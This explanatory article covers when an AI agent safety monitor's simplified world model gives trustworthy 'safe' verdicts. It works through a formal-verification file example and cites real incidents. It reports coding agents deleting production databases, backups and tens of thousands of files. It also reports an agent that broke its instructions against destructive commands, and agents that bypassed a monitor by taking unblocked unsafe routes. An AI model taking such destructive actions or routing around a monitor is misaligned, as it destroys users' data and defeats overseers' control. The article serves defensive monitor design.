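# When a safety monitor's simplified world model can be trusted for agentic AI

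## What a safety monitor's world model is, and how it can mislead

A safety monitor for an AI agent watches the agent's actions and may warn about them, block them or stop the agent. To judge an action before it happens, the monitor needs some description of what the action will do. That description is always far simpler than the computer, network and outside services the agent works in, so a correct calculation on it can still give the wrong answer about the real system. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, has long studied when an answer about a simplified description also holds for the real system.

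*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes these agents as systems in which a large language model selects and orders tool calls, sub-tasks or robotic actions. A tool is an ordinary program function with a name and arguments, such as one that reads a file, sends a message or deletes a folder. The agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request and writes a call. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the output as text, called the observation. The model then receives the observation along with everything before it and writes the next call, until it writes a final answer instead. To prevent harm, a monitor must act after the model writes a call and before the software runs it. *ToolSafe* (2026), for example, uses a second language model at this point to judge the proposed call, given the request and the history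 so far.

At that moment the call has no consequences to inspect, so the monitor must predict them. Even a monitor that only compares each call with a list of forbidden commands is in effect predicting that a command's effects depend on its wording alone. That assumption fails when harm builds up over several steps. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records such a case from July 2025. A product manager, Anuraag Gupta, reported that Google's coding assistant Gemini CLI tried and failed to create a folder, then moved files as if the folder existed. Moving a file into a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead, and each further move then overwrites the result of the last. All but one of the files disappeared, although any one of the moves alone would only have renamed a file.

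To catch this, a monitor has to keep track, from step to step, of which folders exist and what is now stored under each name. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) argues more generally that the whole trace of calls, arguments, observations and intermediate state needs to be secured. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) similarly treats safety as a matter of how requests, tool outputs and actions relate across an interaction.

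Researchers call a description that supports such predictions a world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a learned world model by two functions. The first turns the history of observations and actions, h, into an internal state z = e(h). The second takes that state and an action and gives a probability distribution over what comes next, including the next internal state and any safety cost. A hand-written table of rules can fill the same two roles. Wang and colleagues warn that the internal state may not match the true state, and that two histories that look alike for completing a task may differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. This warning also applies to hand-written rules.

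### One file, two copies and a setting

An example with a single file makes these ideas exact. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, in enough detail that the effect of the next action depends on nothing else. In the example, a state of the real system, called a *concrete state*, is a triple (L, R, m). L is 1 if a local copy of the file exists and 0 if not, and R is the same for a remote copy. The variable m is 1 if mirroring is on and 0 if not. When mirroring is on, deleting the local copy also deletes the remote one.

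An *action* is something the agent can do, which here means calling either the upload tool or the delete tool. A *transition* is a single step, which consists of a state, an action, and a state that results. Upload turns (1, R, m) into (1, 1, m). Delete turns (1, R, 0) into (0, R, 0), and it turns (1, R, 1) into (0, 0, 1). Neither tool does anything without a local copy, and neither ever changes m.

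A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens, so that every violation shows up after finitely many steps. The property here is L + R ≥ 1: at least one copy survives at all times. ("The file will eventually reach the server" is a requirement of another type, since no finite run of failures rules out a later success.)

The monitor's *abstract model* keeps only L and R from each triple. The *abstraction function* α maps each concrete state to the abstract state that stands for it, here by dropping the last entry: α(L, R, m) = (L, R). This reduces the eight concrete states to four abstract ones. Removing states, variables or transitions to make a model smaller is called *pruning*. Anyone who builds a monitor has to prune, because forty yes-or-no facts about a computer already give about a trillion states, and an ordinary laptop has far more than forty such facts.

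In the monitor's model, delete changes (1, 1) to (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (0, 0). The model's predictions for delete compare with the real transitions as follows.

| Real state before delete | Real state after | After applying α | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

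Three of the four predictions are right. Suppose a user asks the agent to free disk space, and the file exists only on the laptop. The agent proposes to upload it and then delete the local copy. In the model, the state goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1) to (0, 1), so there is always at least one copy, and the monitor allows both calls. With m = 0, the real system follows the same path. With m = 1, it goes from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1), and the file is lost, even though the monitor calculated correctly. A model built only to forecast how much disk space the deletion frees would also treat the two histories as the same, which is the problem Wang and colleagues describe.

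In formal verification, an *over-approximation* allows every behaviour of the concrete system and perhaps more, while an *under-approximation* contains only real behaviours but may omit some. If the concrete system covers users with mirroring on and users with mirroring off, the monitor's model is an under-approximation. It contains the step from (1, 1) to (0, 1), which occurs with mirroring off, but omits the step from (1, 1) to (0, 0), which occurs with mirroring on. For one user who always has mirroring on, the model is neither, because it contains a step that never happens and omits the one that does.

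Dropping m only partly explains the loss, because a model with the same four states could still let delete lead from (1, 1) to either (0, 1) or (0, 0). That model is an over-approximation. A monitor built on it would flag every deletion of an uploaded file, including the fatal one and the many harmless ones. Under conditions that the next section sets out, a verdict of "safe" on an over-approximation also holds for the concrete system. An under-approximation gives no such assurance, but any violation found on it is real, which makes it useful for finding faults.

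A monitor is *sound* if, given its stated assumptions, its verdict "safe" is never wrong about the concrete system. The example monitor is sound wherever mirroring is off. But this condition appears nowhere in the model, so nobody reading the model would know to check it.

### Deletions that reach further than expected

Some commercial products have features that closely resemble what the variable m represents. Google's *Stream & mirror files with Drive for desktop* tells users that changes to mirrored files on one device "reflect everywhere". Real mirroring also uploads new files automatically, which the example leaves out. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, states in its documentation that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" (a volume is a unit of storage).

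In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Jer Crane, who runs the company, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying things out, when it ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. The volume held the live database and, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* also reported, the backups. One call removed both in nine seconds. Asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but a language model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence about what caused the action. The evidence for how the delete call behaved is stronger, because the host, Railway, confirmed it. Abdelwahab's *Your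 AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, describes a cascading delete that made the backups appear unavailable, through an interface that offered no undo.

Railway later recovered the data. It also keeps off-site backups against disasters, and its dashboard already gave users 48 hours to reverse the same deletion, though the interface the agent used did not. The triple (L, R, m) leaves out these facts too. Other services also let users recover deleted files. According to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*, users have 30 days to bring back files deleted from its cloud storage. A University of Chicago law professor used Dropbox to recover lecture notes that an agent had erased, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported in November 2026. So the example's concrete state,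 the triple, is also a simplification of any real storage service. A monitor whose model lacks the grace period will count some recoverable files as lost and give a needless warning, which is much less serious than approving the loss, as a monitor whose model lacks mirroring will do.

### Four ways a correct calculation can mislead

A user can come to harm even when the monitor computes flawlessly. The model may omit a behaviour, the monitor may misread the current state, the property being checked may be the wrong one, or the agent may not obey the verdict. Wang and colleagues divide the failures of learned world models along similar lines, with separate stages for state, dynamics, evaluation and action. Omitted behaviours and misread states are the subject here because both concern how well the model matches the system it represents.

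Like mirroring, the effect of a link between folders is a behaviour that a world model can omit. In September 2026 TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a developer's claim that the agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. The agent was rebuilding a testing environment that contained Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. The story rests on a Reddit post that its writer has since removed, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the mechanism is clear. In a model where every folder holds only its own contents, deleting a test folder cannot affect anything outside it, so a monitor with that model would have approved the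 call.

A misread state can cause harm even when every transition in the model is right. In the file example with mirroring off, the monitor's four-state model matches the real system at every step. The agent calls upload, the tool reports that it has accepted the file, and the monitor records (1, 1). The transfer then fails in the background, so the real state is still (1, 0, 0). The monitor approves the next delete, which leads to (0, 0, 0). In Gemini CLI's missing-folder case, the agent made the same type of error when it applied ordinary rules for moving files to a folder structure that did not exist.

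Some cases contain both faults. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* describes an agent whose script deleted a folder it took to be empty, erasing 15 years of family photographs. The photographs were also missing from iCloud, as expected if the folder was mirrored there. The family recovered them from an earlier backup.

Which of the two faults a failure counts as also depends on which variables the model includes. If m is added to the monitor's model, with the correct transitions for both of its values, the model no longer omits anything in the example, but the monitor now has to determine the value of m. If it records m = 0 on a laptop where mirroring is on, it approves the same deletion and the same file is lost, this time because the monitor misread the state. Adding a variable helps only to the extent that the monitor can observe it or assumes the worst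 about it.

A monitor can also check the wrong property, and a better model does not fix that. L + R ≥ 1 counts copies but ignores their contents. If the remote copy is a week old and the user has worked on the local one since, deleting the local copy leaves L + R = 1, which satisfies the property, but destroys a week's work. Stating requirements precisely is hard, and using language models to do it has not yet solved the problem. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from plain language into PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems, had the right meaning.

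If a monitor only advises an agent, the agent can disobey it. Crane's agent had been given written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them, and it later listed those instructions while admitting that it had broken them. Crane concluded, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's request. A monitor that only adds a warning to the agent's input has no more power over the agent than those instructions had.

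Blocking the call is stronger, but it stops only that call. In the file example, an agent that is forbidden to call delete can still erase a file's contents if it has a command that overwrites files. Dantas and colleagues summarise one study of agents that handle customer transactions, in which the monitor stopped 94% of the unsafe actions. In most settings, though, the agents finished fewer than one in twenty tasks correctly and without a violation, because they turned to unsafe routes that the monitor had not blocked. This is a single study in a narrow field, and Dantas and colleagues want to see it replicated before anyone relies on the numbers.

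## When a safety proof on the simplified model holds for the real system

The four-state model in the file example allowed a deletion that destroyed the file, because delete could do something on the real laptop that it could not do in the model. Formal verification has an exact test for this fault, which is whether a *simulation relation* exists. A simulation relation pairs concrete and abstract states so that the abstract model can match every concrete step. If one exists, a proof that the model never violates a safety property also holds for the real system.

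The definition comes from model checking, which automatically checks whether a system with finitely many states has a given property. *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* (Grumberg, 2002) gives three conditions that the pairing must meet.

- The start condition: every initial state of the concrete system has a partner among the initial states of the abstract model.
- The label condition: partners have the same labels. A label is a yes-or-no fact that the property refers to, such as "at least one copy exists".
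- The step condition: if s and a are partners, and the concrete system can go from s to s′ in one step, then the abstract model can go from a in one step to some a′ that is a partner of s′.

A monitor judges particular calls, so the matching step should also use the same action, so that a real upload is matched by an abstract upload. In the file example, the natural abstract state to match with a concrete state (L, R, m) is α(L, R, m) = (L, R).

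### The proof, and the step where it can fail

An agent that can delete a file at any time can lose it, so suppose the agent calls delete only when a remote copy exists. This rule is part of the concrete system, which includes the agent, and the abstract model can include it too because it depends only on R. If the file starts out only on the laptop, the agent can reach only (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) in the original four-state model. Each of these states has at least one copy, so L + R ≥ 1 holds in the model.

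A safety proof on the abstract model also holds for the concrete system, here the laptop, under the conditions of the following theorem. If a simulation relation pairs the concrete system with the abstract model, and no run of the abstract model reaches a violation, then no run of the concrete system does either.

The proof is by induction on the length of a run. Let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be a concrete run, meaning that s₀ is an initial state and each later state is one step from the state before it. We claim that the abstract model has a run a₀, a₁, …, aₙ in which each aᵢ is a partner of sᵢ. For n = 0, the start condition gives a₀. Now suppose the claim holds for every run of n steps, and take a run of n + 1 steps. Its first n steps have a matching abstract run that ends in aₙ, a partner of sₙ. The concrete system can step from sₙ to sₙ₊₁, so by the step condition the abstract model can step from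 aₙ to some partner of sₙ₊₁. Taking this partner as aₙ₊₁ proves the claim for n + 1 steps.

Suppose some concrete run ended in a state with no copies. Its abstract counterpart would end in a partner of that state, and by the label condition the partner would also have no copies. But no abstract run reaches such a state, so the concrete run cannot exist. The argument holds for any n, so the guarantee covers runs of every length.

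If mirroring is off on every laptop in question, the only initial state is (1, 0, 0), the three conditions hold, and so does the proof. With mirroring on, the concrete system has the run (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1). The first two states have the partners (1, 0) and (1, 1). For the third, the step condition requires a delete from (1, 1) to (0, 0), but the model has no such transition. The induction stops there, so it gives no information about the third state or anything that happens afterwards.

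No other way of pairing the states would work, because if any simulation relation existed, the theorem would imply that a laptop with mirroring on never loses the file, which is false. Studying the abstract model more closely would not reveal the problem either, because the step condition covers every step of the *concrete* system. Checking it requires a description of what the real tools do.

### Building a model that passes the test

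Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, give a recipe for models that meet the step condition by construction. The abstract model has a transition from a to b whenever at least one concrete state that α maps to a has a transition to at least one concrete state that α maps to b. An abstract state is initial whenever α maps at least one concrete initial state to it. The recipe is called *existential abstraction* because "at least one" is an existential claim. According to *Abstraction and Abstraction Refinement*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Model Checking*, it is the form of abstraction most widely used in practice.

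In the file example, (1, 1) stands for the concrete states (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Delete takes (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1). The recipe therefore gives the abstract delete two possible results.

| Abstract state | After upload | After delete |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) or (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

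This is the sound model, the over-approximation from the previous section that flags every deletion of an uploaded file. With mirroring off, the path behind the warning, (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0), is a *spurious counterexample*, meaning that it leads to a violation but exists only in the model. Refinement, which a later section covers, removes such paths. The sound model can still be used to prove, for example, that an agent that only uploads never loses the file, whatever the mirroring setting.

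The recipe satisfies the start and step conditions, but the label condition depends on the choice of α. Suppose a modeller keeps only L. The abstract state L = 0 then stands for (0, 1, 0), where the file is safe on the server, and (0, 0, 0), where it is gone. No single label is right for both. To stay sound, the monitor has to treat the merged state as a violation, so it will flag every deletion of a local copy.

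Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot had already developed a more general theory, called *abstract interpretation*, in 1977. It analyses a program by running it on descriptions of its data instead of the data itself. The map α, extended to sets, turns a set of concrete states into the set of abstract states that stand for them. A second map, γ, turns a set of abstract states back into all the concrete states they stand for. The two maps form a *Galois connection* if, for every set X of concrete states and every set A of abstract states, α(X) ⊆ A exactly when X ⊆ γ(A).

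We can therefore find the most precise sound abstract version of any tool by applying γ, then the real tool, then α. Cousot (1996) explains that a Galois connection ensures that such a version exists. For delete at (1, 1), γ gives {(1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1)}, the real delete turns this into {(0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)}, and α gives {(0, 1), (0, 0)}, the entry in the table. Any sound version of delete must allow at least these two results. A version that allowed more would also be sound, but it would give more false alarms.

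Even when each step is modeled as precisely as possible, the model loses information over several steps. For a laptop with two uploaded files, the model allows a run in which deleting one file's local copy leaves its remote copy intact, but deleting the other file's local copy destroys both copies. No real laptop in the example behaves like this, because neither tool changes the mirroring setting between the two calls. These extra runs can only cause needless warnings.

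For a large system, following the recipe exactly means going through all the states that the abstraction was supposed to avoid. Clarke and colleagues therefore compute a rougher model directly from the program's text. The exact recipe requires a single concrete state that satisfies every clause in the description of a step. Their shortcut checks each clause separately and accepts a transition even if each clause needs a different concrete state. This can add transitions but never removes one, so the result is still an over-approximation. With these methods, they verified a processor component with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

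One of their smaller examples, a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, shows how much a good α can discard. They replaced one of the factors and the output with their remainders after division by a small number. This loses nothing the check needs, because the remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors. They did this for 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. The product of these divisors is 110,880, more than the 65,536 values the output can take, and no two divisors share a common factor, so the five remainders together determine the output. The whole verification took under half an hour on a workstation of the time, while checking the circuit directly was impractical.

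### Which claims carry over

The theorem covers more than safety properties. Grumberg states it for every property in a logic whose formulas make claims about *all* runs from a state, including claims such as "every request is eventually granted". For such claims, the runs are infinite and every state must have a next step. Any claim in this logic that is true of the over-approximation is also true of the concrete system. A claim that is false of the over-approximation may still be true of the concrete system, because the run that violates it may be one that the abstraction added.

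Claims that some run *exists* do not carry over from the model to the real system. In the sound file model, the run (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) frees the laptop's disk space and keeps a copy, so the task can be finished safely in the model. With mirroring on, no sequence of uploads and deletions does this. The model has the run only because it combines both mirroring settings. A monitor therefore cannot rely on an over-approximation to assure a user that a safe way to do the job remains.

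Claims about recovery are easy to get wrong for the same reason. "Whatever happens, the user can still get the file back" combines the two types of claim, because it means that from every reachable state some run leads to recovery. It is easy to mistake for a safety property. Apple, for example, has a 30-day limit for recovering deleted files. If α maps both a file deleted five days ago and a file deleted forty days ago to the abstract state "deleted", existential abstraction gives "deleted" a transition to "restored", because the first file can still be recovered. Recovery is then possible from every state in the model, even though the older file is permanently lost.

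If an under-approximation has a run that violates the safety property or finishes the task, the concrete system has one too. But a safety proof on an under-approximation, unlike one on an over-approximation, may not hold for the concrete system.

A system can satisfy a universal claim without doing anything useful. For example, an agent that never touches any files satisfies the claim that it never loses one. Clarke and colleagues had this problem with the multiplier. Their specification accepted either the right product or an overflow signal, so a circuit that always signalled overflow would have passed, and they needed a further check with a different abstraction to exclude it. They also point out that showing on the abstract model that a system never gets stuck requires proving the stronger property that it makes progress on every run. In a footnote, one of the three says that people should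 want to prove this stronger property anyway.

### What bisimulation adds, and what it costs

Claims about what is possible carry over only if the matching works in both directions. A *bisimulation* is a simulation relation that also meets the reverse conditions, so that every abstract initial state has a concrete partner and the concrete system can match every step of the abstract model. Grumberg gives the corresponding theorem that, when a bisimulation links two systems, any property in a much richer logic is true of one exactly when it is true of the other. This logic covers claims of both types and mixtures of them, such as the one about recovery.

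In the file example, a bisimulation cannot pair (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) with the same abstract state, because delete leads from them to states with different labels. It must also keep (1, 0, 0) apart from (1, 0, 1), because uploading leads from them to those two states. The mirroring setting stops mattering only after the local copy is gone, so (0, 1, 0) can merge with (0, 1, 1), and (0, 0, 0) with (0, 0, 1). This reduces the eight states to six, compared with four in the sound model that drops m.

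Such a small saving seems to be typical. Clarke and colleagues found that requiring an exact match generally allowed very little simplification, so they left out most of the details. In *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL*, Dams, Grumberg and Gerth merge states that can simulate each other. This shrinks a model further than bisimulation does and still preserves both the truth and falsity of claims about all runs.

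This drawback can be acceptable when the model is used for planning as well as for checking. In *Abstraction in Situation Calculus Action Theories*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance relate a coarse description of an agent's actions to a detailed one by a form of bisimulation, in which a small program of detailed actions implements each coarse action. They prove that if the coarse description guarantees that a plan reaches a goal, the detailed description guarantees that some way of carrying out the plan reaches it too. In their example, an agent has to deliver an express parcel to a café. One route passes through a place that the agent may not drive to in bad weather or with an express parcel. The coarse description leaves out weather and express service, but it has a variable "priority" that is true in either case, and it closes the route to priority parcels. Without that condition,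 it would allow a plan that the agent could not carry out. When facts are missing, the detailed actions that work may differ from one possible situation to the next, so the agent may know that a way to carry out the plan exists without knowing which one it is.

### Which kinds of pruning keep the guarantee

Monitor builders shrink models in many ways besides dropping a variable and merging the states that then look alike. The table sorts the common ones by whether a "safe" verdict on the smaller model still holds for the real system.

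| What the builder removes | When "safe" carries over |
|---|---|
| Differences between merged states | The merged state keeps every member's transitions, and counts as a violation if any member is one |
| Variables irrelevant to the property | The description of what depends on what is complete |
| Unreachable states | The search for reachable states included every real starting point and every real transition |
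| Redundant orderings of actions | The actions are independent, the property ignores the states in between, and no action is postponed for ever |
| Everything beyond a fixed number of steps | Only for that number of steps |
| Unlikely branches | Not in general |
| Behaviour absent from the logs | Not in general |

*Cone of influence reduction* is a mechanical way to identify irrelevant variables. It starts with the variables in the property, adds every variable that affects the next value of one already in the set, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. Every variable outside the set can then be removed. Gordon, Kaufmann and Ray (2010), in *The Right Tools for the Job*, used two proof-checking programs to verify that the method is correct for circuits. One program checked that the reduced circuit is bisimilar to the original, and the other checked that bisimilar systems satisfy the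 same formulas about their runs. A formula that uses only variables in the set therefore holds for the reduced circuit exactly when it holds for the original.

In the file example, the set starts as {L, R}. The value of R after a delete depends on m, so m is added to the set. Since m depends on nothing else, the process ends there. The test therefore forbids removing m, the step that led to the loss of the file, but a variable for the colour of the file's icon could safely be removed. However, the test relies on a written description of the tools. If the person who described the effect of delete did not know about mirroring, m would not appear in the description, and the test would not detect the omission.

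The standard test also keeps a variable throughout if it matters anywhere. *On-the-fly Cone-of-Influence Reduction for Model Checking Concurrent Software*, by Telbisz, Bajczi and colleagues, presents a method that instead checks in each state whether any later statement relevant to the property can still use the variable's value. On a large set of programs, the method simplified about 20% of statements on average and cut the time for computing next states by more than 30%. It can help with the mirroring setting, which matters while a local copy exists but not afterwards.

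Removing unreachable states is safe, but the check for reachability must count the user's actions as transitions of the concrete system, along with tool calls. If mirroring is off at the start and neither tool changes it, all four states with m = 1 look unreachable from the tool calls alone. But a user can turn mirroring on in the settings menu while the agent is working, which makes states with m = 1 reachable.

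Ten different files can be uploaded in 3,628,800 orders, all of which end in the same state. *Partial order reduction* saves work by exploring only some of the orders, but it needs a guarantee that each order it skips is equivalent to one it explores. According to *Revisiting Stateful Partial-Order Reduction* (2024), the first such methods date from about 35 years earlier. They rely on independence between actions. RWTH Aachen's lecture course *Advanced model checking* defines two actions as independent if, wherever both are possible, neither prevents the other and both orders lead to the same state. Uploading and deleting the same file are not independent, since deleting first leaves nothing to upload. Deleting a test folder and editing a live project are independent in a model where folders hold only their own contents, but not on a computer where the test folder contains a link into the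 project.

Independence alone is not enough. In an example from the RWTH Aachen slides, one process can take a single step into a forbidden state while another goes round a loop of three harmless steps. At every point, a careless reduction explores the next step of the loop and postpones the dangerous one. Because the loop never ends, the dangerous step is never explored, and the reduced model is safe although the full system is not. An agent that repeatedly checks a status page while a background deletion waits to run has the same structure. To prevent this, the reduction must explore every action that is possible somewhere on a loop of the reduced model at least once on that loop.

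Limited look-ahead gives a true but smaller guarantee. If the monitor explores every run of an over-approximation for k steps and finds no violation, the induction holds for k steps, so the real system is safe for that long. From (1, 0), looking one step ahead shows that uploading is harmless but reveals nothing about the deletion that follows. In a model with N states, a run can reach any reachable state within N − 1 steps, so looking three steps ahead in the four-state model is enough to determine whether runs of any length are safe. Realistic models have far too many states for this bound to be much help.

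Keeping only the likely branches removes real transitions, and the step condition covers every real transition, however rare. If one laptop in fifty has mirroring on, a builder who drops the transition from (1, 1) to (0, 0) as improbable gets back the original faulty model. The builder may be able to bound the probability of everything removed, which gives a weaker guarantee, discussed in a later section. A model that contains only logged behaviour has the same defect, and nobody knows what is missing from it. Logs from laptops with mirroring off would reproduce the faulty model exactly, no matter how many were collected.

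### A traffic light that counts only to three

In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) built a monitor around a pruned model. The monitor can override the commands of a traffic light's controller. It minimises the long-run average of two penalties, one for each override and one for any imbalance between the longest north–south queue and the longest east–west queue. They call it a shield, although that term usually means a monitor that allows only actions that leave a way to stay safe.

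A state records the number of cars waiting on each of four roads and the controller's current command. Queues have no fixed maximum, so the full model has infinitely many states. The shield's model therefore caps each queue, at first at three, where "three" means three or more cars. This gives 512 states. Raising the cap to 30 gives about 1.8 million states and increases the time to compute a shield from a fraction of a second to 15 seconds.

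Existential abstraction would give the capped state every transition available to any queue of three or more. Pranger and colleagues give it only the transitions of a queue of exactly three. In their worked example, this happens to omit no possible transition, because each queue grows or shrinks by at most one car per step. A queue of three can fall to two or stay at the cap, and a queue of ten can only stay at the cap. The probabilities are wrong for long queues, however, because the model assigns a queue of ten the same chance of dropping to two in one step as a queue of three. The costs are also wrong. With three cars waiting in one direction and ten in the other, the real imbalance is seven, but in the capped model it is zero. The label condition therefore fails, because states with very different costs share one abstract state.

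In a simulation of a single crossing, Pranger and colleagues shifted most of the traffic onto one road and tested shields with override penalties of 5, 7 and 9. Where the penalty was high, the shield did little at first and began to intervene only after the cap on queue length had been raised several times. The cap seems to explain the delay. With every queue capped at three, the model cannot represent an imbalance greater than three in any one step, so an override appears not worth the penalty. Eventually all three shields cut waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with the controller alone. Shields at six junctions in a simulated part of Helsinki did similarly well when a road closure diverted traffic.

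These results are good, but they come from simulation. Pranger and colleagues say they aim to make an agent strictly meet safety and performance requirements at run time. Their method, however, computes the policy with the lowest average cost in the capped model, given the current estimates of the probabilities, and they prove no theorem that extends this result to the uncapped model. A policy with a low average cost can also still perform badly at any single moment. The model with a cap of three could not support a guarantee such as "no queue ever exceeds twenty cars" either, because the capped state represents queues both below and above that limit.

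After the first 1,000 seconds, the system raises each cap every 500 seconds to the longest queue it has observed on that road. In one run the caps went from three on every road to 8, 7, 11 and 4. The model therefore improves only after a queue has exceeded its cap. For a traffic light this means some minutes of poorly chosen signals, but a file monitor that learned about mirroring this way would do so only after a file had been lost.

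## What changes when the monitor blocks actions and sees only part of the state

The proof in the previous section took the agent's behaviour as given and showed that none of its runs reaches a violation. For a monitor that blocks calls, the proof must instead show that at every point the monitor can permit at least one action after which the system stays safe, however the environment responds. The model must therefore include every response the real environment can give. An over-approximation does this, but it may also include extra actions, so the safe action in the model may not be available in the real system.

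Suppose that deleting a file moves it to the trash, that a restore tool can bring it back, and that the user can do without the file for one step but not two in a row. A small model has only two states, "present" and "deleted", and does not track whether the trash still holds the file. As in the earlier example of Apple's 30-day limit, existential abstraction gives this model a restore transition from "deleted" to "present". A monitor that uses the model can permit a deletion because it can require the restore tool at the next step. If a clean-up program has emptied the trash by then, the restore fails and the file stays missing for a second step.

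Yet the model passes the test for a simulation relation, because the step condition applies only to steps the laptop can take, and a laptop with an empty trash cannot take a restore step.

### Matching actions as well as responses

A stricter relation, *alternating simulation*, does check this. According to *A Simpler Alternative* (2022), it began as a relation between games with many players. Tabuada later simplified it to two players, a controller that picks actions and an environment that picks what happens next. A monitor that blocks calls is a controller that may leave the agent several actions to pick from. Apart from the conditions on starting states and labels, alternating simulation requires the following of every real state s and its abstract partner a:

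- For every action that the model allows in a, some action is available in s such that, for every state s′ to which the real action can lead, the abstract action can lead to some partner of s′.

Each action the model allows must have a counterpart in the real system, and the model must include every response the real system can give to that counterpart. The trash model fails this test because in "deleted" it allows an action that leads only to "present", and no action does that on a laptop with an empty trash.

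*Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) cites the theorem that makes alternating simulation useful. If this relation holds between the model and the real system, then for every controller designed on the model there is a controller for the real system that produces only behaviour matching what the model allows. However, the real system's controller may need information that the model's controller did not.

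*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) shows this with a system of three states and two actions, 0 and 1. In state 2, action 1 leads to state 1 and action 0 changes nothing. In state 3, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The abstract model merges states 2 and 3, and action 0 leads from the merged state to state 1. Alternating simulation holds because the real system can match the abstract action 0 by taking action 1 in state 2 and action 0 in state 3. But a controller that receives only the merged state has to start with the same action in states 2 and 3, and in one of them that action changes nothing.

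The same thing can happen with files. In state 2, a deleted file might survive only in the laptop's trash, and in state 3 only on the server, with a separate restore tool for each. A monitor that records only "recoverable" cannot tell which tool to require. Trying both would restore the file within two steps, but the monitor's model predicts that one step is enough, and this user cannot wait for two.

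A second drawback, noted by Reissig and colleagues, is that translating abstract actions into real ones can require the real controller to contain the whole abstract model, which may have millions of states and billions of transitions.

### The conditions for applying a verdict directly

To remove both drawbacks, Reissig and colleagues introduced the *feedback refinement relation*, which requires the same action on both sides. When an abstraction function α gives each real state x a single abstract state, the relation comes down to two conditions, which Meyer, Girard and Witrant (2017), in *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models*, state in essentially this form:

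- Every action that the model allows in α(x) is available in x.
- If such an action can take the real system from x to x′, then it can take the model from α(x) to α(x′).

Under these conditions, the monitor can apply its verdict for α(x) when the real system is in state x. Let W be a set of safe abstract states such that the monitor permits at least one action in each, and every result of a permitted action is also in W. Suppose α(x) is in W. By the first condition, the actions that the monitor permits for α(x) exist in x. By the second, if such an action leads to a real state x′, then α(x′) is one of the results in the model, so it is also in W. The same argument applies at every later step, so the real system never leaves the states that W represents, and the monitor always has an action to permit. As before, every real state that an abstract state in W represents must actually be safe.

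Reissig and colleagues also prove that both conditions are necessary. They hold whenever every controller that fits the model can run on the real system through α without producing behaviour that the model lacks.

The four-state model in which delete always leaves the remote copy intact fails the second condition, because with mirroring on, the real result is (0, 0). The trash model fails the first. A builder can repair it by removing restore from the "deleted" state, or by keeping restore and adding "deleted" as a second possible result, since a real tool usually returns an error when it has nothing to restore. With either repair, the monitor can no longer allow a deletion on the grounds that restore will undo it.

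Calbert and colleagues explain that under the simpler rule, the controller's choice can depend only on the abstract state, even if more detailed information is available. The model must then include every result an action could have across all the real states behind an abstract state, and there may be so many that no safe strategy exists. They consider the relation well suited to controllers that have only the abstract state, which is the usual situation for a monitor with a small model.

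### Computing a shield for a water tank

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a procedure for computing a shield, a monitor that permits an action only if it leaves a way to stay safe. The procedure was designed for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, but it uses no information about how the agent works inside.

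Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Each second, the agent sets the inflow valve to open or closed, and it must learn which settings save heating energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds.

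The procedure starts by turning the safety property into an automaton, a simple machine that reads an observation and an action at each step and enters a failure state as soon as the property is violated. For the tank, this automaton must track how recently the valve switched. A second automaton reads the same observations and actions and describes the environment. It must accept every sequence the real environment can produce, which makes it an over-approximation. Here it encodes the limits on inflow and outflow but omits heating, because energy use is irrelevant to safety. The agent can always open or close the valve, so the condition that permitted actions exist is automatically met.

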